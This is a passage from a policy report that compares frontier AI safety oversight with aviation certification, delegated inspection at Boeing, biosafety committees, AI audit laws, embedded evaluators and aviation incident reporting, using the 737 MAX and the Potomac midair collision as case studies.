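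Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

There is a serious argument for the change. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, the risk may not fall by much, and less careful companies may end up in the lead. A promise a company would not keep under pressure also gives the public false confidence, and Anthropic at least made the change openly. But competitors were always going to exist, and the old promise was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company's business. Under the new wording, it lapses in a close race, when pausing would hurt the business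 but is also important. OpenAI had already added a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The FAA and ASTM revise their standards too, but a manufacturer that wants a weaker battery test must persuade the FAA to accept it, while Anthropic needed no outside approval. California's SB 53 does little to change this. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer can lawfully weaken its framework as long as it explains why. The EU's code goes somewhat further, because the AI Office receives each update and can object that the new framework no longer meets the AI Act's requirements.

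### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have been much slower to accept AI in their own field. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap in 2020. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) describes how EASA then proceeded by level of autonomy. It issued guidance for systems that assist people in December 2021, followed in February 2023 by a draft for systems that work more closely with them. It planned to issue guidance for fully autonomous systems in 2028. In November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, with accompanying acceptable means of compliance.

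The FAA's July 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it goes into an aircraft from AI that keeps learning in service. The first kind fits existing practice better, because the system the FAA examines is the one that flies. The agency intends to start with applications where a mistake would do little harm and to rely on industry consensus standards where it can. A joint American and European committee has been working on the main standard since 2019. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this standard was still forthcoming in August 2026.

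DO-178C calls for developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement, but no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to one. EASA's answer is to extend the development process. Engineers usually draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, with extra stages in the middle for preparing the data, training the model and checking what it has learned. The developer must define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate and show that it behaves stably throughout that range, including at the edges. The developer must also quantify how much worse the system may perform on data outside its training set.

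So far this has worked best where errors matter less. Christensen and colleagues cite a runway-sign classifier as one of a few applications shown to be compatible with conventional methods up to level C, two levels below the most critical. For anything more dangerous, testing a sample of inputs is not enough. Levy and Perl favour a statistical tool that estimates how often a network fails when its inputs change slightly. It came within 1 per cent of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks, and it uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound its sampling error. For scores between 0 and 1, the inequality requires about ln(40)/(2*t*²) samples to achieve a margin of *t* with 95 per cent confidence. That is about 18,000 samples for a margin of one percentage point, and nearly two billion billion for a margin of one in a billion, the scale of aviation's target.

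ACAS X, a new family of collision avoidance systems, chooses its advice to pilots from a precomputed table. In raw form the table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could send one aircraft towards another. Christensen and colleagues compared the network with the table at every point and stored the correct answer wherever the two differed. In simplified versions of the system, their best networks got at least 97 per cent of the entries right, and a small correction table handled the rest. The combined program for horizontal manoeuvres was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table and matched it at every point.

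The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this experiment, so the method is still unproven on a real system. It also requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for a chatbot.

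## Who checks compliance

Once a regulator has accepted a means of compliance, someone has to confirm that the developer used it properly and that the product passed. In delegated inspection, which is common, people outside the agency do this on its behalf, and they may include the developer's own employees.

### Why regulators delegate

Regulators delegate compliance checks mainly because they can't hire enough experts. Certifying an airliner requires thousands of technical findings, and the engineers who best understand a new flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Delegation also saves time, because an engineer at the factory can approve a routine drawing that might otherwise wait weeks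 for government approval.

A manufacturer's employees have a conflict of interest when they check its designs. They depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion, and a finding against a design can delay a product their colleagues have spent years on. An agency that stops doing technical work also gradually loses the ability to judge it. Its engineers get less practice, some leave for industry, and the rest increasingly rely on the company to tell them which questions are important.

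### Boeing employees with FAA powers

Congress expressly allowed aviation regulators to delegate work to private individuals in 1950, and the current statute lets the FAA withdraw a delegation at any time. For decades the agency itself appointed engineers at each manufacturer. The company paid them, but they dealt directly with FAA staff on technical questions. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company. Boeing received this authority in 2009. From then on Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX there were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw their work.

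For each part of a new design, the manufacturer writes a certification plan that lists the rules that apply and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. An authorised employee of the manufacturer reviews the evidence for a delegated finding and signs a statement that the design complies. In principle, the FAA keeps the novel and most dangerous items and delegates more of the rest as it gains confidence in the manufacturer.

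### New engines on an old aircraft

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, after Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Updating the 737 was faster than designing a new aircraft. The FAA treated the MAX as an amendment to the 737's 1967 type certificate, so its review concentrated on what Boeing had changed. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

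The MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward than the old ones. When the nose was high, they generated extra lift that made the pilot's controls feel too light to meet the FAA's rules. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The original version activated only in an unusual high-speed turn, when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were high. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

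Test flights in 2016 showed a similar problem at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover it, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger the software, which could act again five seconds after the pilots' last correction.

Boeing rated an unintended activation as "hazardous" at worst, one step below "catastrophic". Under the FAA's guidance on single failures, a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The lower rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds, using a standard procedure for a tail that moves on its own. Boeing reconsidered the rating after the 2016 change and kept it.

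The FAA knew that MCAS existed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version. But key certification engineers said they did not, and the group that decided how much training pilots needed did not know either. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the training group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. Boeing managers approved the stronger, low-speed version the same day. In November, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two employees had deceived the training group, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld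 information from him.

While certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated more and more of the work to Boeing itself. It initially gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, including the flight-control plan that covered MCAS. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who could not keep up. All 189 people on board died. The previous evening a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing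 factors, including reliance on one sensor, assumptions about how pilots would respond, missing information in the manual and maintenance mistakes.

The FAA then told airlines to make sure that crews knew the standard procedure. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people died, and within days regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report had neglected the crew's own errors, including leaving the engines near take-off power. Even so, the pilots had been warned about the fault and had tried the prescribed response.

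### What delegation caused

Some of the failures could have happened even if the FAA had delegated nothing. An engineer who received a safety assessment with the old 0.6-degree limit would have judged the wrong system, whether he worked for Boeing or the FAA. Boeing withheld other information too. In its final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also learned in 2017 that the alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, but it did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

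The four-second assumption had a separate origin in guidance that the FAA accepted and manufacturers had used for years. In September 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the alarms that a false sensor reading also sets off. The test pilots therefore dealt only with the tail movement, while the Lion Air crew also had a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. An FAA engineer who followed the same guidance might well have approved the same tests.

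Delegation made it less likely that anyone would catch these errors. The House committee found that at least four of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the 10-second result, but found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Once Boeing had the flight-control plan, FAA engineers had less reason to look at MCAS again.

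A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the MAX. The panel thought that if these specialists had known the full details, they would probably have required a special review of the unusual way MCAS used the tail, which might have exposed the danger.

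But a larger FAA staff would not have been enough. The House committee also described FAA specialists who objected that debris from a burst engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, a danger known since the Sioux City crash. FAA managers accepted Boeing's position even though these specialists worked for the government and had the necessary information.

A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary viewed delegation much more favorably. It reported in January 2020 that the system was sound, a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the silence of the four employees. It also found that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. That is plausible, since a new certificate would not have corrected the assumption about pilots.

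### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

Congress addressed each of these problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating certain findings that rest on those assumptions. Since January 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each person a manufacturer newly selects to act on the agency's behalf. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties.

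In February 2024, an expert committee set up on Congress's orders reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its members, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. A month earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and left out the four bolts that secured it. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing each new MAX's airworthiness certificate in November 2019, so a government inspector had approved this aircraft, but by then the cabin lining covered the place where the bolts were missing. The mistake had occurred earlier, in work that Boeing was responsible for supervising.

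In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, instead of the usual five. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA can now compare Boeing's findings with its own, which it could not do while Boeing issued all the certificates.

### Biosafety committees

American biotechnology has relied on local committees to check compliance for almost as long as it has had rules. Under the NIH Guidelines, an institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews proposed experiments, sets the level of containment and reports serious accidents and violations to NIH. It must have at least five members, two of whom represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the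 institution. The institution chooses the members and registers the committee with NIH, which can suspend or end funding if the institution breaks the rules. Hospitals that take part in only a few gene therapy trials often pay a commercial company to run the committee.

Members are often scientists who review their colleagues' projects. They may not vote on their own projects, but they know that the same colleagues may soon review their work. The institution also earns grant money from the research it is checking.

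Nobody has measured whether the committees reduce accidents, so the evidence comes mainly from individual cases. In 1980 the committee at the University of California, San Diego, found that a virologist's laboratory had cloned a virus the Guidelines did not then allow, and stopped the work. When the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked nearly 400 committees for their minutes in 2004, many could not produce useful records and some had apparently never met. The group later discovered that Texas A&M University had failed to report a researcher's infection with *Brucella* bacteria in 2006. Federal officials suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens, and the university paid $1 million. The duty to report came from a separate law on dangerous pathogens, which had its own penalties and inspectors.

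Reported accidents are an ambiguous measure of compliance. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reported 28 incidents with engineered organisms to NIH between January 2015 and June 2020, according to records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained. That total could reflect careless laboratories or an unusually honest committee.

NIH has since made the committees easier to examine. It publishes their membership lists and requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held from 1 June 2025. Outsiders previously had to request minutes. Later in 2025, NIH began a broader review of its biosafety policy and invited public comment, partly because the Guidelines depend on whether an experiment uses recombinant or synthetic DNA and so can miss dangerous work with natural pathogens. Published minutes should at least make it possible to spot a committee that never meets,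 but they are less useful for judging how carefully members read a proposal.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

No American agency approves frontier AI models, so there are no official compliance findings to delegate. State legislators have tried to require private audits instead. According to CSIS, drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators dropped the requirement from the final versions. Developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

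Illinois kept the audit duty in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act shares the computing and revenue thresholds of California's SB 53 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act requires screening for conflicts of interest.

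The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If it skips the audit, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the public report may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

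California took almost the opposite approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit or take on a client if another relationship would impair their objectivity. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work.

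SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, for those who show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

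An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, along with plans for the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed both cuts in a letter but still called the rest of the bill premature. A developer's main incentive to hire a verifier is now legal. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

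Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and open the register that year. The order also told the agency to advise him by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verifiers inside frontier developers' offices. Illinois will require audits without deciding who may perform them. A developer could choose one of California's official verifiers for its Illinois audit, but neither state requires developers to hire one.

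An audit is also only as demanding as the document it checks against. Khan (2026) makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a similar annual audit in the federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Khan objects that the audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily. DO-178C has a similar gap, since software can perfectly match a bad specification.

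### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, provides for much the same checks without a law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and use, checking among other things whether they help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats, and tries to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

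The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump described the arrangement as self-policing.

At the meeting on 3 December, the companies also agreed to form the internal team and announce a process for monitoring their models by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement carried in a Reuters report in The Standard. The deadline for hiring the external auditor is the same. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on the last day of December would therefore start work a month before the standards for judging the company are due. Early auditors could help improve those standards, but a clean report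 in the first weeks would mean little.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In a September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with the same promise. An embedded evaluator can ask staff why they made a decision and look at training records, while one who receives only a finished model may miss problems the developer already knows about.

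Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving this access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can tell readers that it has removed information and whether it agrees with the removal.

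Other evaluators get less information. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish freely.

Money is a greater concern with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Accenture does not meet that standard, and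 a critical report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, among them METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord, which calls for less access than Altman promised. This difference matters because the MAX's certification engineers also had formal access to Boeing's documents, but nobody showed them the ones they needed.

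The control that each company or institution has over its checker is easiest to compare side by side.

| Checker | Who selects | Who pays | Who accredits | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorised employees | Boeing, subject to FAA approval | Boeing | FAA | Boeing as employer; FAA can withdraw their authority |
| Biosafety committee | The institution | The institution | Nobody, though NIH registers it | The institution |
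| Illinois auditor | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the law requires competence | The developer, in practice |
| California verifier | A developer that wants one | The developer | Government Operations Agency | The developer; the agency can end its official status |
| Accord auditor | The company | The company | Nobody | The company |
| Embedded evaluator | The laboratory | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits may pay for themselves | Nobody | The laboratory |

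Boeing's authorised employees use a power that belongs to the FAA, although Boeing appears to have as much of a conflict of interest as any AI developer in this table. If they refuse to sign, Boeing lacks a finding it needs for its certificate, and if the FAA loses confidence in them, the FAA can do the work itself. A developer in Illinois can keep selling its model after a bad audit, though it must publish the report and may have to pay a fine. The accord does not require developers to publish the report.

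UA.News reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The two roles are similar in access, but an American bank examiner represents a government agency, and the bank cannot ask for a different examiner or end the arrangement. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, and it has already removed one important promise from its safety policy. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the wider practice as access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time.

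Government could do the checking itself. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, official assessment might be both faster and more independent than building a market of private auditors. The FAA's reason for delegating is weaker when there are so few companies to inspect. But expertise would still be scarce, so the government would have to compete with the laboratories for the same specialists. It would also have to persuade the laboratories to give its assessors access.

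Congress may consider whether to make audits compulsory. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois's annual audit might survive. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

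## Incident reporting and independent investigation

Audits and inspections always miss some faults, so a regulator also needs to learn what goes wrong once a product is in use. In aviation, people report dangerous events, independent investigators explain the serious ones and recommend changes, and the FAA can make a repair compulsory. This process has fixed many hazards, but it can stop at any step.

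### Reports that protect the reporter

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took the programme over in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts may phone for details, and then they remove the person's name and put the account in a database that anyone can search. If a report points to an urgent hazard,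 they alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it, but they cannot order anyone to act.

In return, the FAA offers reporters limited immunity. If it learns of a violation another way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided the mistake was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within 10 days. The FAA can still record the violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and neither does anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The immunity gives a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace a personal incentive to report it.

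NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make, but not a reliable measure of how often those mistakes happen, since many people never notice a close call or don't report it. For equipment, the FAA relies on mandatory reports. A manufacturer must report certain failures within 24 hours of determining that they occurred, including fires caused by a faulty system and the loss of more than one hydraulic system. The duty depends on the type of failure, so it applies even if nobody was hurt.

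### From a crash to a compulsory fix

The NTSB investigates accidents but does not write aviation rules, so it has no regulations to defend. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, enter the site and test the wreckage. It also invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to lend technical staff, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. Board members then vote on the probable cause. Nobody may use the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate. However, the Board's independence has been less secure since President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

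When the Board sends a safety recommendation to the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive specifies an inspection, repair or operating limit and a deadline, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that does not comply. The FAA normally asks for public comment first but can skip this step in an emergency. It used an emergency directive to ground about 171 aircraft in January 2024, the day after the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines MAX.

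Airworthiness directives can be this fast because each one deals with a known defect in a known product. They don't help when the danger comes from an air route, or when every aircraft meets the rules but the rules should require better equipment. The FAA then has to redesign the route or write a new regulation, and an NTSB recommendation may wait years.

### The claimed 83 per cent fall in risk

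*Safer Skies* (Duke, 2003) recounts that in 1997 the White House challenged the FAA and the airlines to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent from its 1994–96 level within ten years. Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which looked for causes common to many accidents and agreed on measures that airlines would mostly adopt voluntarily. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* says that by 2007 the team had reported an 83 per cent reduction.

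The team measured something slightly different from the original target. It counted accidents in "full planeload equivalents", the share of the people on board who died. A crash that kills 20 out of 100 people adds 0.2, and one that kills everybody adds 1, whatever the size of the aircraft. A rate of fatal accidents would count both crashes equally. The fatality risk is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of flights.

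The result depends on very few crashes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents in US airline service that destroyed an aircraft or killed someone. Together they amount to 13.9 full planeloads of deaths in 23 years, or about 0.6 a year, so one crash that kills everyone on board can greatly change a short-term average. The starting years were unusually bad, with several such crashes, including TWA flight 800 in 1996, so some improvement was likely even if nobody had done anything. The end date also made the improvement look larger, because it came before February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed all 49 people on board.

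Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. According to MIT News, Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, calculated that the risk of death fell from one per 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–97 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007. That is a fall of 52 per cent. If the United States had only matched this trend, 48 per cent of its original risk would have remained, but the claimed reduction left 17 per cent. On this rough comparison, American risk ended up about 65 per cent lower than the world trend would predict. The periods and measures don't quite match, and other countries adopted some of the same safety measures, so the true effect of the American programme could be larger or smaller.

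Even that extra reduction was not all due to CAST. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, which dates the 83 per cent fall to 1998–2008, also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. One of those regulations required airliners to carry improved terrain warning systems by 2005, addressing the type of accident that killed the passengers on the TWA flight in 1974. GAO said in 2000 that the programme could better coordinate the evaluation of its measures. Sharing safety data very likely helped, but nobody can attribute the whole fall to it.

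### A collision the data had predicted

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's recommended maximum of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep the two apart. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the airliners, often at night while wearing goggles with a narrow field of view. This helicopter was too high, at about 278 feet, and its crew told the controller twice that they could see the jet, though they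 were probably looking at a different aircraft or at none.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave Congress the Board's full analysis, including years of data on close calls around the airport.

| Data | What it showed around the airport | Who had it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme they run with the FAA; the FAA's air traffic branch had limited access |
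| Cockpit warnings to climb or descend | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | The data-sharing programme, which did not actively monitor the ground recordings |
| Radar tracks | 348 passes within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA |
| Automated risk detection | 390 passes a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
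| Army helicopters' flight data | Nothing, because the Army did not collect it | Nobody |

The FAA's air traffic branch had access to most of this information. Its automated system flagged 874 events near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but staff who reviewed them mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. A helicopter could pass dangerously close to an airliner while both crews followed the procedures, so checking compliance was bound to miss much of the danger. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports.

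The helicopter pilots and operators who could have flown differently often did not know about the problem. When an airliner's collision system warns its crew about a helicopter without the same equipment, the helicopter's pilot may never hear about it, and the FAA had no established process for telling helicopter operators. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had set off such warnings. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for data, and it barely used its own reporting system. Pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash.

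Local controllers had identified the danger. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group that proposed moving or removing Route 4. Homendy says senior managers never explained to members why nothing happened. The group then asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules also required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could not produce records of one.

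The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, which put it in an awkward position. A separate FAA office had supervised the air traffic branch since 2004, but managers in that branch were still judging evidence about routes and traffic levels they were responsible for. Some staff feared retaliation, and one air traffic safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB until she retired. The NTSB could investigate the FAA independently only after the crash, and even then the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information it had agreed to provide.

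The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after 67 people died. On 11 March the NTSB recommended closing part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the affected runway, and three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether. The FAA has also barred controllers there from relying solely on pilots to keep their distance by sight, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

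The NTSB adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026. Its report, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), attributes the collision to the route design, the FAA's failure to act on its data and weak safety management in the Army, among other causes. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that the Army's own investigation, released in October, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management".

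One recommendation was much older. Aircraft in busy airspace must generally broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) says the NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that its existing ADS-B rules were adequate and that it would not pursue new ones. A simulation after the crash suggested that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The warning they received came about 20 seconds before impact and did not give the helicopter's location.

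Congress then tried to require ADS-B In, which the FAA had declined to do. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would impose that requirement and close a loophole for military flights. The Pentagon withdrew its support just before the House voted in February. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* gives the result as 264 to 133, one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed under the fast-track procedure. In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, victims' families objected that some of the technology in that bill was not ready to install, so operators would ask for waivers.

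On 17 November Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that there was no bill text yet, and Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, noted that the military provisions were still under negotiation. The FAA has had the legal power to require this equipment on civil aircraft all along. An independent investigator could repeatedly explain why the equipment was needed, but could not make the FAA require it.

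### Gene therapy's missing reports

In the Potomac case, many of the reports reached the FAA but did little good. In a large group of American gene therapy trials in the 1990s, most reports did not reach NIH on time.

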